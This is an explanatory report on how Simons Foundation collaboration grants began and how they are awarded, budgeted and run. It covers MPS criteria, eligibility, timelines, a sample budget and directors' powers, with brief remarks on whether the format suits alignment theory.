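# Simons Foundation collaborations: how the grants work, how they compare with programme-manager funding, and whether they suit alignment theory

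## What a Simons Collaboration is and how the form began

A Simons Collaboration is a research grant that pays a team of scientists, usually at several universities, to work on one problem for a fixed number of years. One of the scientists directs the team and answers to the funder. The money comes from the Simons Foundation, a private philanthropy in New York that gives mainly to mathematics and basic science. Jim Simons, a mathematician who made his fortune in finance, founded it with his wife Marilyn. The foundation settled on this form of grant in 2012 and has since funded teams that study the origin of life, the physics of glass, the microbes of the Pacific, black holes and the mathematics of fair algorithms.

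The Simons Foundation defines a collaboration loosely. *Simons Collaborations in Ecology and Evolution*, a call for proposals whose first deadline fell in October 2025, describes one as a group of investigators, often from different disciplines, who work together on "a timely and important problem". Many teams on ordinary grants would also fit that description. A collaboration differs from them in its rules on who runs the team, how the team applies, and when the funding ends.

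### Director, investigators and money

The fullest descriptions of a director's job come from the foundation's autism programme, the Simons Foundation Autism Research Initiative (SFARI). In a 2020 call for a collaboration on sex differences in autism, SFARI made the director responsible for the scientific agenda, coordination of the other groups, contracts and finances, and progress reports. The director could also change which groups were on the team and how much each received as the needs of the work changed.

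The principal investigators, or PIs, work under the director. Each leads one of the funded groups and is responsible for its part of the work. A PI is nearly always a professor with their own students and laboratory or office. SFARI required at least two PIs besides the director, but actual teams are larger. The Simons Foundation's *Working as a Team*, a short history of the programme, gives a range of about ten to more than 75 investigators. The grant pays for their graduate students and postdoctoral fellows (researchers a few years past the doctorate), conferences, travel, and computers or laboratory equipment. A collaboration's leaders confer at least once a month, and each collaboration holds an annual meeting at the foundation's headquarters.

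A team applies in two steps. The would-be director first sends a letter of intent, a short application that sets out the problem and names the core PIs. Only teams the foundation then invites may submit a full proposal. SFARI allowed four pages for the scientific case. The neuroscience and ecology programmes call the letter a "vision statement". The mathematics and physical sciences (MPS) division asks, among other things, for a recent opening in the field and for goals it can measure progress against.

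The headline sum includes indirect costs, which universities take from most grants to pay for buildings, administration and other shared overheads. SFARI counted 20 percent for these within its $8 million ceiling, and the MPS rules in the University of Guelph's *Simons Collaborations in Mathematics and Physical Sciences 2020* likewise put up to 20 percent inside the budget. If the 20 percent is calculated on direct costs, an $8 million award leaves about $6.7 million for research.

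According to Carleton University's *Simons Collaborations in Mathematics and the Physical Sciences*, a guide for its applicants to the 2026 round, an MPS collaboration receives four years of funding. The foundation then reviews the collaboration's scientific impact and, if satisfied, funds it for up to three more years, for a maximum of seven.

### The weekend at Buttermilk Falls

The idea for the collaborations grew out of the foundation's autism research. Jim and Marilyn Simons started the foundation in 1994 for their charitable giving, with no particular mission. In 2003 a friend gathered a roundtable of neuroscientists for them, where the couple learned that autism is very largely genetic and that few great scientists were working on it. The foundation then started SFARI, its autism research initiative. By early 2012 Jim Simons thought SFARI had succeeded and wanted to repeat it in other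 fields, with many scientists making long-term progress towards one important goal.

He and Marilyn Simons took the question to a weekend meeting at the Buttermilk Falls Inn, a small resort on the Hudson River in Milton. The biologist David Baltimore chaired it, and the guests came from physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. The foundation's accounts differ on how many attended. *Working as a Team* gives 18 scientists and some foundation staff, while *Simons Collaborations*, an article from about 2017, gives "nearly two dozen", which might include the staff.

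Stacey Greenebaum, the Simons Foundation's first employee, recorded the Simonses' questions in the foundation's *Tell Us About the Special*. They wanted to know whether goal-driven collaborative projects made sense for the foundation and, if so, which areas of research were ready to advance in the next ten years. The scientists were also to propose criteria for choosing projects. They agreed unanimously that the foundation should go ahead.

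Simons wrote in *My Guiding Principles* that approval came with three conditions: the goal had to be extremely important, there had to be a reasonable chance of achieving it, and the leadership had to be outstanding. He had in mind efforts that would involve a fairly large number of investigators from institutions around the world and last "as long as 10 years, or perhaps even more".

The unanimous vote should not carry much weight. Every account of the weekend comes from the foundation or its founder, and the guests had an interest in the answer. They used the meeting to propose collaborations, and two of these, on the origins of life and on what Simons named the "global brain", started soon afterwards. Scientists will seldom tell a philanthropist not to pay for large scientific teams. The three conditions are more informative than the vote, but none of them concerns collaboration. A lone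 genius with a great problem and a fair chance of solving it would satisfy them all. The guests seem to have assumed that a team was the right approach, and the conditions only help to choose between teams.

The second condition also proved flexible. In a later call for neuroscience proposals, the Simons Foundation (2022) said it particularly wanted research that other funders had overlooked or thought too risky, and its president, David Spergel, spoke of encouraging neuroscientists "to take big risks". That seems to conflict with requiring a reasonable chance of success. Greenebaum's account partly reconciles the two, since she describes projects that are promising, even ripe, but too risky or administratively awkward for a government agency. On that reading, the risk is partly a matter of the agency's perception. Simons, however, did not expect the collaborations to achieve every goal.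 In the 2017 article he doubted that the foundation would have all the answers in ten years, but thought it would probably have "advanced the subjects a fair amount". That is a much easier standard than achieving the goal, so a funder should decide in advance which of the two to judge a collaboration by.

The early practice matched what Simons had said about duration. The Simons Foundation's *Foundation Announces Simons Collaboration on the Global Brain* (2014) dates the collaboration's launch to 1 July 2014, and the foundation's *Why We Need Computation to Understand the Brain* (2026) gives 2025 as its last year of funding. The collaboration grew from an idea championed by Bill Newsome, a Stanford neuroscientist, of recording from whole groups of neurons instead of one neuron at a time. It supported more than 100 investigators in all. It was looser than the word "team" suggests, because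 the foundation awarded each grant within it to one theorist and one experimentalist, who had to work out together how to analyse the data.

In mathematics and theoretical physics the case for a team is less obvious. Experimental physicists may need hundreds of people to work on one expensive machine, but theorists can do most of their daily work without direct help from anyone, as Andrew Millis, then the foundation's associate director for physics, pointed out in the 2017 article. He acknowledged that the foundation could have given the same people the same money as individual grants, without requiring them to talk to each other. He called the collaborations "an experiment" in a different way of working, which he hoped would produce better science. He thought the early signs were good because people who would not otherwise have worked together were doing creative work. That is weak evidence,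 since the grants pay for joint work, and the experiment as Millis described it had no control group to show whether the collaborations produced better science than individual grants would have.

### Four versions of the same grant

Either the autism programme copied the MPS terms almost exactly, or MPS copied the autism programme's. The ecology and evolution programme gives five years with one possible renewal, and suggests a budget of $1 million to $4 million a year. Neuroscience has departed furthest from the MPS pattern. In November 2022 the foundation committed $250 million over ten years to new neuroscience collaborations. It then launched a ten-year collaboration on ecological neuroscience, which studies how the world's opportunities for action shape the brain's representation of the world (Simons Foundation, 2025).

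On 2 November 2026 the Simons Foundation (2026) announced another collaboration, on brain energetics, the study of how the brain obtains, distributes and uses energy and how that limits what it can compute. idw's *ISTA Professor Secures $3 Million to Study How Energy Shapes Brain Function* (2026), a press release from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, gives its funding as $80 million over ten years, with 26 investigators in the United States, Austria, Britain and Norway. Thomas Clandinin of Stanford University leads it. Wu Tsai Neuro, Stanford's neuroscience institute, says that he will "co-direct" it, so having a single director is customary but not required.

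Tim Vogels, a computational neuroscientist at the Austrian institute and one of the 26 investigators, will receive $3 million, close to an equal share of the $80 million. His group will build computer models that link mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, to the activity of neurons, and experimenters elsewhere in the collaboration will use the models as test beds. Later, his group and others at Stanford, the Allen Institute and the University of Oslo will model larger networks of neurons.

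| Version | Size | Term and renewal | Terms as given by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and physical sciences (MPS) | Up to $2 million a year, $8 million in the first term, indirect costs included | Four years, then a review and up to three more years | Carleton University |
| Autism research (2020 call) | Up to $8 million in the first term, including 20 percent indirect costs | Four years, with a possible extension of three | SFARI |
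| Ecology and evolution | Suggested $1–4 million a year, including 20 percent indirect costs | Five years, with one possible renewal | Simons Foundation |
| Neuroscience (brain energetics) | $80 million in all | Ten years | idw |

The commonly quoted figures of $8 million and seven years therefore apply only to MPS and the autism call. Brain energetics averages $8 million a year, four times the annual MPS ceiling. The foundation announced it as a ten-year programme from the start, whereas an MPS team can count on only four years. A second five-year term in ecology and evolution would also bring the total there to ten years, the limit *Working as a Team* gives for the life sciences.

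MPS does not require a team to span several institutions, so a strong group inside one mathematics department could in principle apply. Carleton's guide lists collaborations between institutions and across borders only as permitted. Most teams do span several institutions, as Simons had imagined from the beginning, because few universities employ enough of the best people on any one narrow problem.

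### What the name does not cover, and how many there are

The collaborations are easily confused with three other things the foundation funds. A Simons Investigator award supports one scientist's own research, with no team or common goal. The Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing is a physical centre in Berkeley. The foundation created it because the computer scientists it consulted wanted an institute for their field and nothing else. The Flatiron Institute is the foundation's in-house research centre in New York, where staff scientists do computational work. It also goes back to the weekend at Buttermilk Falls, where someone suggested an institute for data science.

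The Simons Foundation counted 10 collaborations in about 2017 and 18 in 2020, and it listed 25 in November 2026. Of those 25, 20 are in mathematics, physics, astronomy or computer science, three are in neuroscience and two are in marine and microbial life. Two of the 20 are close to artificial intelligence. Omer Reingold leads one on the theory of algorithmic fairness, and Surya Ganguli leads one on the physics of learning and neural computation. Both leaders are at Stanford.

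The list of 25 leaves out collaborations that have ended. Nine missing collaborations appear in the foundation's other articles: Origins of Life, the Global Brain, Ocean Processes and Ecology, the Many Electron Problem, Homological Mirror Symmetry, Hidden Symmetries and Fusion Energy, Cracking the Glass Problem, the Non-Perturbative Bootstrap, and Special Holonomy in Geometry, Analysis and Physics. That makes at least 34 since 2012, and probably a few more.

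## Choosing the problem and winning the grant

An MPS team has to satisfy six criteria: a recent opening for progress, a milestone, measurable goals, need for the money, strong leaders, and a plan for working together. These criteria have barely changed in ten years. The University of Guelph's notice of the 2020 round lists them in the same words as the Simons Foundation's call for 2025 awards, and two of them appear almost word for word in Philanthropy New York's *Simons Foundation Invites LOIs for Significant Mathematical, Theoretical Studies* (2015).

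The guests at Buttermilk Falls wanted a reasonable chance of reaching the goal. The MPS criteria do not mention the chance of success, but the criterion of a recent opening serves much the same purpose, because a reviewer can check whether something has changed in a field far more easily than estimate the probability of proving a theorem.

### What the criteria exclude

The foundation wants a topic where "a significant, new development" has created a new area to explore or given an established field a new direction. That excludes most famous open problems most of the time. Eminent number theorists could not propose to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, without a recent idea that gave them a way in. A field that makes steady progress would also struggle, though ordinary grants already serve such fields.

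New data, new computing methods and new concepts have all counted as openings. For the collaboration on black holes and strong gravity, one of three new awards in the Simons Foundation's *2025 Annual Meeting* (2025), the new data came from detectors that now record gravitational waves from colliding black holes, so theorists can compare their models with observations. Learning the Universe, one of two new awards in the Simons Foundation's *Annual Meeting 2021* (2021), had new computing methods. Another 2021 award, on "global categorical symmetries", had a broader notion of symmetry that had recently come out of work in mathematics and physics.

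Surya Ganguli's collaboration on the physics of learning started mainly from the puzzle that AI was advancing quickly but largely by trial and error. His team argued that it was time for a concerted effort to find the principles that make AI work. Apparently an unexplained success can count as an opening for a collaboration, even when the team's public summary names no new method for explaining it.

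The foundation has also been lenient about evidence that the time is right. Mirror symmetry, a link between physical theories that was later found to connect distant branches of mathematics, dates from the late 1980s. The foundation announced a collaboration on it in *New Simons Collaborations* (2015), writing that the time was "now ripe" to prove the main theorems but naming no recent breakthrough. The proposal may have named one, and a team in the same position should do so, because any applicant can claim that the time is ripe.

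On paper, the milestone criterion is the strictest. The questions may be "concrete or conceptual", but there should be "little doubt" that answering them would be a major milestone. A team can meet this criterion however unsure it is of finding the answers, which leaves room for risky projects.

In practice, "little doubt" also requires agreement. If half the specialists in a field think a question is central and the other half think it is confused, reviewers will have plenty of doubt, even if the question later turns out to be central. The criterion therefore puts young fields such as alignment theory at a disadvantage to fields that settled long ago which problems matter.

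A further difficulty with conceptual questions is that reviewers can agree an answer would be very important and still have no idea what one would look like. The It from Qubit collaboration applied quantum information theory, the study of how quantum systems store and process information, to gravity. The Simons Foundation's *It from Qubit* lists "Do black holes have interiors?" as one of the six questions behind the collaboration. Nobody can enter a black hole and report back, so any answer would depend on accepting some theory of quantum gravity. A team with a question like this should say what evidence or proof would settle it.

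Applicants who rely on their university's summary of the call may miss this criterion. UC Santa Cruz's *Two Open Calls* (2025), a notice to its science faculty, and Carleton University's guide to the 2026–27 round both leave out the "little doubt" sentence, perhaps only to save space.

The requirement for measurable goals excludes open-ended exploration. The foundation asks for "clearly defined initial activities" and goals by which it can measure progress and success, though the director can change the research directions later. Learning the Universe is an example of a definite plan. The team wants to work out the conditions in which the universe began from observations of galaxies. It would choose a possible set of starting conditions, simulate what they would lead to, compare the result with real galaxies, and repeat this many times. Full simulations are too slow for that, so the team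 would first improve the simulations, then train machine-learning models on a small number of them to make the work millions or billions of times faster, and develop statistical methods to use the results. An outsider could check each step and see if the plan had stalled there.

The foundation must also see its support as critical to the project. This excludes work that would go ahead anyway, but not people who are already well funded. Applicants have to list their other grants, but the foundation tells them that overlap is not a consideration. The black holes team argued that without a joint effort of physicists, mathematicians, computer scientists and observers, "we are bound to miss groundbreaking discoveries". That may be true, but almost any team could write it. A better case would name something that separate grants do not fund, such as postdocs who divide their time between two fields,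 or software that everyone needs but no single professor has a reason to write.

The foundation calls the excellence of the scientific leadership "one of the main criteria", and describes no other criterion this way. It also wants outstanding researchers at a range of career stages, so a team made up entirely of senior professors does not qualify. The team must organise the project so that its members work together. A set of individual projects under a shared title fails this criterion, even if each project is good.

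### Eight goals, from a theorem to a meeting of two fields

The Simons Foundation lists eight MPS collaborations that finished between 2021 and 2024 and describes the goal of each in a sentence or two. These descriptions are useful for comparing kinds of goal, but they are weak evidence about the proposals, which were longer and presumably more specific. The goals in the table are the foundation's, and the last column is inferred from them.

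| Collaboration and first year | Stated goal | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Homological Mirror Symmetry (2015) | Prove it in full generality and explore its applications | Which cases have a proof |
| Many Electron Problem (2014) | Find new ways to calculate how many interacting electrons behave | Whether the methods give correct answers in known cases |
| Arithmetic Geometry, Number Theory, and Computation (2017) | Turn deep theory into computation and use the tools to test ideas | Whether the software works, and what it has computed |
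| Cracking the Glass Problem (2016) | Address disorder and behaviour far from equilibrium, building on three existing approaches | Whether the approaches agree with each other and with experiments |
| Non-perturbative Bootstrap (2016) | Map and understand the whole space of quantum field theories | Which theories the team newly understands |
| Special Holonomy (2016) | Advance the theory and applications of certain curved spaces | New theorems and examples, with no finishing line |
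| Algorithms and Geometry (2014) | Address fundamental questions where mathematics meets computer science | Very little |
| It from Qubit (2015) | Join fundamental physics and quantum information theory, and so reach deep problems | Whether the two communities worked together |

Homological mirror symmetry is the easiest to judge. Mirror symmetry pairs up geometric spaces that look nothing alike, so that a question about one in algebraic geometry becomes a question about the other in symplectic geometry, a branch of mathematics that grew out of mechanics. A proof either covers a given class of spaces or it does not, so a reviewer in the fourth year could list which cases the team had finished and which remained. In 2020 Yuri Tschinkel, who directs the MPS division, told the Simons Foundation that the group might well carry out "what they had initially proposed" within its seven years. He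 could make that comparison only because the proposal was definite. The drawback is that aiming for a theorem leaves little room for a change of plan. If the team had found something more interesting along the way, a strict reviewer could still have marked the team down.

The Many Electron Problem collaboration aimed to develop a method of approximation. Electrons repel one another, so the behaviour of each depends on all the others, and an exact calculation soon becomes impossibly long. A reviewer can check a new approximation method by trying it on cases where the answer is known. Andrew Millis directed the collaboration and was also the foundation's associate director for physics when he gave his hopeful early verdict on the whole programme, so he was judging it as both a grantee and a funder.

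The Simons Collaboration on the Nonperturbative Bootstrap chose a goal that it could never fully achieve. Quantum field theory is the mathematical language physicists use for particles, the early universe and many materials. Twentieth-century physicists learned to handle the theories in which interactions are weak. The collaboration's *The Problem of Strong Coupling* calls these "a tiny island in theory space", and the collaboration aims to map the rest. No team will complete that map in seven years, but a reviewer could still ask which strongly interacting theories the team understood in 2020 that nobody had understood in 2016. The foundation asks for ways to measure both progress and success, and this comparison works well only for progress.

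Special holonomy has a milder form of the same problem. If you carry an arrow around a closed loop in a curved space, it may come back pointing in a different direction. This team studied spaces of seven or eight dimensions in which only a limited set of such rotations can occur. The team could prove theorems about these spaces and construct new ones. But the goal "advance the theory" doesn't specify how much progress is needed, so one decent theorem would meet it.

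The foundation's informal standard was lower still for the glass collaboration. Why glass is rigid although its molecules are as disordered as a liquid's is a good scientific question. But when Jim Simons described the group's progress in the 2020 article, his evidence was that whenever he saw the researchers, "they're smiling". This was a passing remark, not a formal assessment, but it is poor evidence of progress because researchers can be happy whatever their results.

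It from Qubit is at the far end, and its stated purpose differs between descriptions. The 2015 announcement described the goal as scientific progress on reconciling quantum mechanics with gravitation. The foundation's page on the collaboration gives the immediate aim as communication, education and collaboration between the two communities, "ultimately" leading to the solution of deep problems in physics.

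A reviewer could check the immediate aim fairly easily. The principal investigators included John Preskill and Dorit Aharonov, who work on quantum computing, and Juan Maldacena and Leonard Susskind, who work on string theory and gravity, so the reviewer could count the papers that people from the two sides wrote together. That count would show whether the two sides had worked together, but whether the collaboration between them was worth the money depends on what the papers contain.

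All eight collaborations ran for at least seven years, so each must have passed its fourth-year review, including those whose public goals nobody could measure. This suggests that either the foundation applies the measurable-goals criterion less strictly than the wording implies, or the full proposals contained more precise goals than the public summaries. Applicants cannot tell which, so it is safer to assume the second.

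### How proposals go wrong

The foundation states only a few outright grounds for refusal. It will not consider a proposal that is mainly experimental, though it will consider experimental work that is essential to the science. It will also stop considering a proposal if the budget justification is insufficient. Other reasons a proposal might fail are inferred from the criteria.

One mistake is to offer a theme instead of a question. The required title format, "Simons Collaboration on" followed by a subject, somewhat encourages this. "Algorithms and Geometry" is a fine title, but it doesn't include the question the team wants to answer. The letter has to state that question, preferably in the first paragraph. A reasonable test of the question is whether two reviewers who read the final results would agree on whether the team had answered it.

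Adding famous names to a team can help, because the foundation judges both letters and full proposals partly on the quality of the proposed PIs. But the full proposal must also cover each PI's relevant past work and how the team will coordinate the research, so it becomes obvious when someone has no job to do. In the 2025–26 round, a person could join any number of letters. For 2026–27, Carleton lists a limit of two letters and one full proposal for each PI or co-investigator. The foundation may have had trouble with people lending their names to projects they would do little work on.

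Goals that nobody could fail to meet usually contain verbs such as "advance", "accelerate" or "foster". A team can fix such a goal by replacing it with a specific result that it might not achieve. For example, a team that planned to foster communication between gravity theorists and quantum information theorists could instead choose one simplified model of quantum gravity and promise to work out how much of its geometry can be calculated from entanglement alone. (Entanglement is the quantum link that makes measurements on separate particles agree more closely than ordinary physics allows.) A reviewer would be able to tell if the team failed.

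A team can also overcorrect by choosing goals that are measurable but unimportant. A competent team will deliver ten workshops and forty papers whether or not it learns anything. The milestone criterion should exclude such goals, because meeting them would not be a major scientific event. It is difficult to find a goal that satisfies both criteria. The mirror symmetry collaboration had one because mathematicians had already stated the conjecture, but most fields have no such conjecture.

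### Who may apply

The director must hold a tenured or equivalent faculty position at an educational institution in the United States or Canada. The position must be on a campus in one of those countries, which excludes American universities' overseas branches, and in a department with a PhD programme. The director must meet these conditions when the team applies and throughout the award. UC Santa Cruz's notice for 2025–26 mentions only American institutions but requires a campus "within these countries", so it probably omits Canada by mistake. Carleton, a Canadian university, lists both countries for 2026–27.

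The other PIs need tenured or tenure-track posts, or equivalents, in any department of an educational institution anywhere in the world. The foundation suggests at least four or five PIs. Among the finished collaborations, it lists five besides the director for arithmetic geometry and 19 for algorithms and geometry. Postdocs and students can work on the grant but cannot be PIs.

Companies and US national laboratories cannot receive grant money, and the grant cannot pay the salaries of laboratory scientists. Those scientists may still join as unfunded members, and the collaboration may pay for their travel. These rules suit pure mathematics, where nearly all the researchers worth funding are professors. They work less well in a field where many leading researchers work in companies or independent institutes, because those researchers cannot lead a funded group.

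The foundation has loosened its rules for applicants who already have other Simons funding. In the 2020 round, a PI on a current collaboration could not join a new letter of intent. By the 2024–25 round they could, as long as they were not on two funded collaborations at once. Simons Investigators may also apply, but holders of an active Math+X award, another Simons grant for researchers, may not be funded directors or PIs.

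### From letter to award

Carleton lists the first four dates below as anticipated for 2026–27. It gives no dates for the last two steps, so those are the previous round's, from UC Santa Cruz.

| Step | What it involves | Date |
|---|---|---|
| University approval | Carleton's own internal form; other universities have their own rules | 22 October 2026 |
| Letter of intent | Three pages, plus one for references and figures | 29 October 2026, noon Eastern time |
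| Answer to the letter | Invitation to submit a full proposal, or refusal | January 2027 |
| Full proposal | Twelve pages, plus two for references and figures | 25 February 2027, noon Eastern time |
| Award notification | Possibly after a presentation in New York | 1 July in the previous round |
| Start of funding | | 1 September in the previous round |

The letter covers the topic, the scientific approach, the practical arrangements for working together, and any preliminary results. The director also sends short biographies of all the PIs, and a list of up to ten publications and current grants for the director alone. Applicants must say how much they used generative AI to write the proposal. The foundation uses the letter to assess "suitability and novelty", so applicants have three pages to show that the problem is newly open and belongs in this programme, which leaves little room for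 a long survey of the field.

Once a team is invited, the director has about eight weeks to expand the three pages into twelve, covering the research plan and how the groups will coordinate. Each PI receiving a separate award must also complete an application, with a four-year budget and a justification for every line, and have their university sign it. The director can't submit the full proposal until all of these applications have arrived. A director who expects an invitation should probably have the PIs draft their budgets over Christmas.

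The team can add PIs between the letter and the full proposal, but after the decision it has to wait until the renewal. The rule was looser in 2020, when the foundation allowed additions "at later stages as the collaboration evolves". So a director should consider in January which skills the project will need in its third year.

Old awards are a poor guide to how much to ask for. Stony Brook University's *Professor Leonardo Rastelli to Lead $10M Simons Collaboration* (2016) announced the bootstrap grant as $10 million over four years for 14 PIs, but the foundation now allows at most $8 million over four years. Teams can spend unevenly from year to year within that total, and the foundation advises applicants to consider the start date when budgeting for postdocs in the first year.

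After reviewing the full proposals, the foundation may invite some teams to New York to present their plans. It expected to make up to two awards in 2020 and up to three in each of 2025 and 2026. It made two in 2021 and three in 2025.

Nobody outside the foundation can work out the odds from those figures, because it does not give the number of applicants. It does for some other MPS programmes. In 2025 it made 50 awards from 154 applications for its mathematics fellowships, and 179 from 560 for its mathematicians' travel grants, so about a third succeeded in each. Collaborations must be far more competitive. The foundation tells applicants that it receives too much interest to advise them on possible proposals, and its *Neuroscience Collaborations Vision Statements Call* says it postponed the timetable after receiving a "high volume" of short applications. If 60 teams sent letters for three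 MPS awards, one in 20 would win, though 60 is only a guess. A rejected team loses little beyond the time it spent applying, since it may reapply as often as it likes.

Directors seem to have published almost nothing about how they won their grants. The closest account is a tribute in the Simons Foundation's *Remembering Jim Simons* by the leaders of PriME, a life-sciences collaboration on communities of microbes. They recall how much time Simons gave them at their first meeting at the foundation, how good his questions were, and "how decisively he moved in kicking off our collaboration". Tributes usually leave out complaints, so this one is a limited guide to the application process, but it suggests that Simons's own enthusiasm mattered a great deal in at least one case. Simons died in 2024, and an MPS team now has to persuade the foundation with a three-page submission, then a twelve-page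 one, and perhaps one visit to New York.

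## Spending the money and running the work

An MPS grant mostly pays for people's time. A team may spend it on postdocs, graduate students, staff scientists, meetings, an administrator, and one month of summer salary a year for each PI. American universities usually pay professors for nine months of the year, and many professors rely on grants for the summer. Only the director can use the grant to teach less, by paying the university to have someone else teach one of their courses.

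The Simons Foundation's *Policies & Procedures*, updated in June 2026, sets the rules for all its grants. No one, including PIs, has to spend a minimum share of their time on the project. The policies don't cap postdoc pay, so a collaboration can outbid other employers for a very good postdoc if it is willing to hire fewer.

The foundation does not fund institutions in China or Hong Kong, even through a subcontract. It pays in dollars and does not cover exchange-rate losses, so a group in Zurich with costs in francs bears that risk.

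### What $8 million buys

Universities may charge indirect costs of up to 20 percent of direct costs, and the foundation does not negotiate the rate. They may not charge indirect costs on tuition, any piece of equipment that costs more than $10,000, or the part of a subcontract above $25,000. For a theory team, tuition is the most important of these exemptions.

The budget below is for ten PIs, including the director, at ten universities. The foundation sets the $8 million total, the 20 percent rate and the limit of one summer month. The other figures are assumptions meant to be plausible for a well-paying American university, and a real team would need to replace them with its own.

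| Item | Assumption | Cost over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect costs | 20 percent of everything except tuition | $1,250,000 |
| PIs' summer salary | Ten PIs, one month a year, $25,000 each with benefits | $1,000,000 |
| Director's reduced teaching | One course a year at $30,000 | $120,000 |
| Administrator | Half-time, $50,000 a year with benefits | $200,000 |
| Workshop or school | One a year at $60,000 | $240,000 |
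| Travel | $10,000 a year for each group | $400,000 |
| Computers and publication fees | $5,000 a year for each group | $200,000 |
| Graduate students | Five, each costing $50,000 a year plus $25,000 tuition | $1,500,000 |
| **Left for postdocs** | | **$3,090,000** |

If a postdoc costs $100,000 a year with benefits, the remaining money pays for about 31 years of postdoc work. That is between seven and eight postdocs at a time, or fewer than one per PI.

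The number of postdoc-years depends on a few choices. Without graduate students, the team could afford about 45. If the PIs gave up their summer salaries, it would gain ten. Hiring a staff programmer at $150,000 a year would reduce the number by six.

The number of PIs matters more than any of these. If the team had 20 PIs, as the algorithms and geometry collaboration did, and every other assumption stayed the same, the extra summer salaries, travel and computers would cost $1.6 million. Only 15 postdoc-years would remain for 20 groups. Having many famous PIs makes a proposal look strong, but each one leaves less money for the people who would do much of the daily work. A director who wants many senior people involved could ask some of them to forgo the summer salary.

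Real collaborations need not divide the money evenly. Kindora, a website that compiles foundations' grants, lists $948,145 to MIT for the arithmetic geometry collaboration and $1,119,152 to Harvard for one on ultra-quantum matter, both under 2025. If each sum covers one year, a single university received about half the annual maximum. These figures are only a rough guide, because the arithmetic geometry collaboration had already finished by then and its payment may have covered a different period.

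A new team usually misses the first year's postdoc hiring. By UC Santa Cruz's dates for the 2026 round, winners had only two months between the notification and the start on 1 September, and mathematics and physics departments make most of their postdoc offers the winter before. The first postdocs will therefore usually arrive in September 2027, and a three-year contract from then ends in August 2030, when the grant's first four years also end. So the 31 postdoc-years probably mean about ten people on one three-year contract each, with no second group unless the foundation renews the grant.

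The team can carry unspent first-year money forward, which may delay later payments but does not reduce the total award. Under the Simons Foundation's rules, a grant with $200,000 or more unspent at the end of a year gets no further payment until the balance falls below $100,000. A group with an equal tenth of this budget would receive $200,000 a year, so it would reach the limit if it spent nothing in its first year. The team can avoid this by budgeting less for the first year. It can also extend the grant once by up to 12 months so that a postdoc who started late can finish. The extension doesn't require permission, but it brings no extra money.

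### What the director can and cannot decide

An MPS director sets the agenda and monitors progress, as a SFARI director does, but has much less control over the money. MPS recognises only one director per collaboration and leaves any other titles, such as deputy director, to the team.

Directors used to have more power. In the 2020 round, according to the University of Guelph's notice, they were responsible for "deciding on research directions and personnel as the collaboration evolves". They can no longer bring in new PIs before the renewal. The foundation has also ended the director's discretionary fund, which could pay for unplanned expenses. It pays each PI's university through a separate award, so most of the money doesn't go through the director.

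Suppose that in the second year one group loses interest, another has an unexpected success, and the director wants to move a postdoc's salary from the first to the second. SFARI's 2020 rules let the director do this, and a programme manager usually could. An MPS director apparently can't, at least not alone. The foundation's grant policies let a university move money between categories within one award, such as from travel to salaries, without approval, but they give no procedure for moving money from one PI's award to another's. A glossary entry mentions "Reallocation Requests" without explaining when a grantee needs one.

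Each award letter overrides the general policies, so it may settle whether a team can redistribute funding during the grant. A director should ask before signing. The Simons Foundation asks applicants to its ecology and evolution programme whether they plan to change the distribution of funding during the grant, and asks for a page on how the team will set priorities and who will decide them. An MPS team should write that page too, even though the foundation doesn't ask for it.

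Ecology and evolution PIs can also receive their money through a subcontract from the director's grant. The director's university then holds the money and agrees terms with the other universities. This adds little cost, because the director's university may charge indirect costs on only the first $25,000 of each subcontract, which comes to at most $5,000. The MPS application form also has a place for subcontracts, but whether MPS would accept them for core PIs is another question to ask the foundation.

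Failing that, the director still controls their own award. It makes sense for that award to cover the shared costs of the administrator, the workshops, a programmer and perhaps two postdocs who will work across groups. This would not replace the old discretionary fund, because the foundation wants a justification for every line of the budget. But the director could shift money between those lines as needs changed.

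Any change to the proposal's aims or research design needs the foundation's written approval beforehand, while minor changes of approach need only be reported. The policies are inconsistent about the penalty for an unapproved change. In one place it "will" end the grant and require the grantee to repay all the money, and in another it "may". Applicants therefore have a reason to write aims that are definite enough to measure but do not depend on one method, because a team that promises to use a particular technique will need permission to abandon it.

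The foundation has much wider powers than the director. It can withhold payments if it judges, "in its sole and absolute discretion", that a grantee has made limited progress, and it can redirect the rest of a grant. Either side can end the grant on 30 days' notice. The four years of funding are therefore expected but not guaranteed, though few people would soon be willing to apply to a funder that often used the 30-day clause.

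The director also answers the scientific questions in the annual report for the whole collaboration, while the other PIs answer administrative ones. An official at every PI's university must sign before the director can submit the report. If reports are late, the foundation withholds payments, suspends the grant after 42 days and may end it after 72. With ten universities, one slow research office can delay the whole report, which is one good argument for paying an administrator.

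### What holds a team together

Since the director has little control over money, the groups need other reasons to work together. The foundation provides one fixed occasion, a two-day annual meeting, and pays for the travel separately from the grant. In the 2018–19 round, according to the University of Guelph, members were also expected to attend monthly meetings and other lectures. The 2020 call mentioned only the annual meeting. Two days a year is enough for people to hear what the others have done, but probably not enough to do anything together.

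Shared postdocs are probably the strongest link between PIs at different universities. The postdoc's next job depends on the joint project, whereas the PIs have many other projects. The foundation requires a postdoc on a research grant to be an employee of one grantee university, so one PI hires the person and the other gets no hire of their own. The PIs should agree in writing on how long the postdoc will spend at each university, because otherwise the postdoc will tend to work more and more with whichever PI is nearby.

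Working groups take time but no money, so a director can start one without asking anybody for funding. A few people from different groups meet by video every week or two on one question, and disband when they have answered it or given up. Schools teach students and new postdocs the methods of the other groups. It from Qubit, which had to teach two communities each other's language, helped to run a two-week summer school at the Perimeter Institute in Ontario in 2016.

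Shared software makes people cooperate without thinking about it. For example, much of the arithmetic geometry collaboration's work went into the L-functions and Modular Forms Database, a free online catalogue of objects that number theorists study, such as elliptic curves (a type of equation central to modern number theory). When a researcher calculates a large table of these objects and their properties and adds it to the catalogue, others can look for patterns in it or test a conjecture on thousands of cases in an afternoon.

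This only works if everyone uses the same names. Two mathematicians may write the same curve in different ways, so the database gives each curve a standard label, and contributors have to agree on the labelling rules before they can combine their tables. They also have to agree on how to check each other's calculations. Once they have agreed on both, they can use each other's results without a meeting.

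Several features of that collaboration made this easier. Its six PIs were at Boston University, Brown, Dartmouth, Harvard and MIT, all in New England, so most of them could visit each other and return the same day. Research scientists at MIT worked on the database, which no professor would have had time to maintain. The database had gone public in 2016, the year before the grant began, so the team did not have to build a community of users from scratch. A team that starts without a common tool will probably spend much of its first two years building one.

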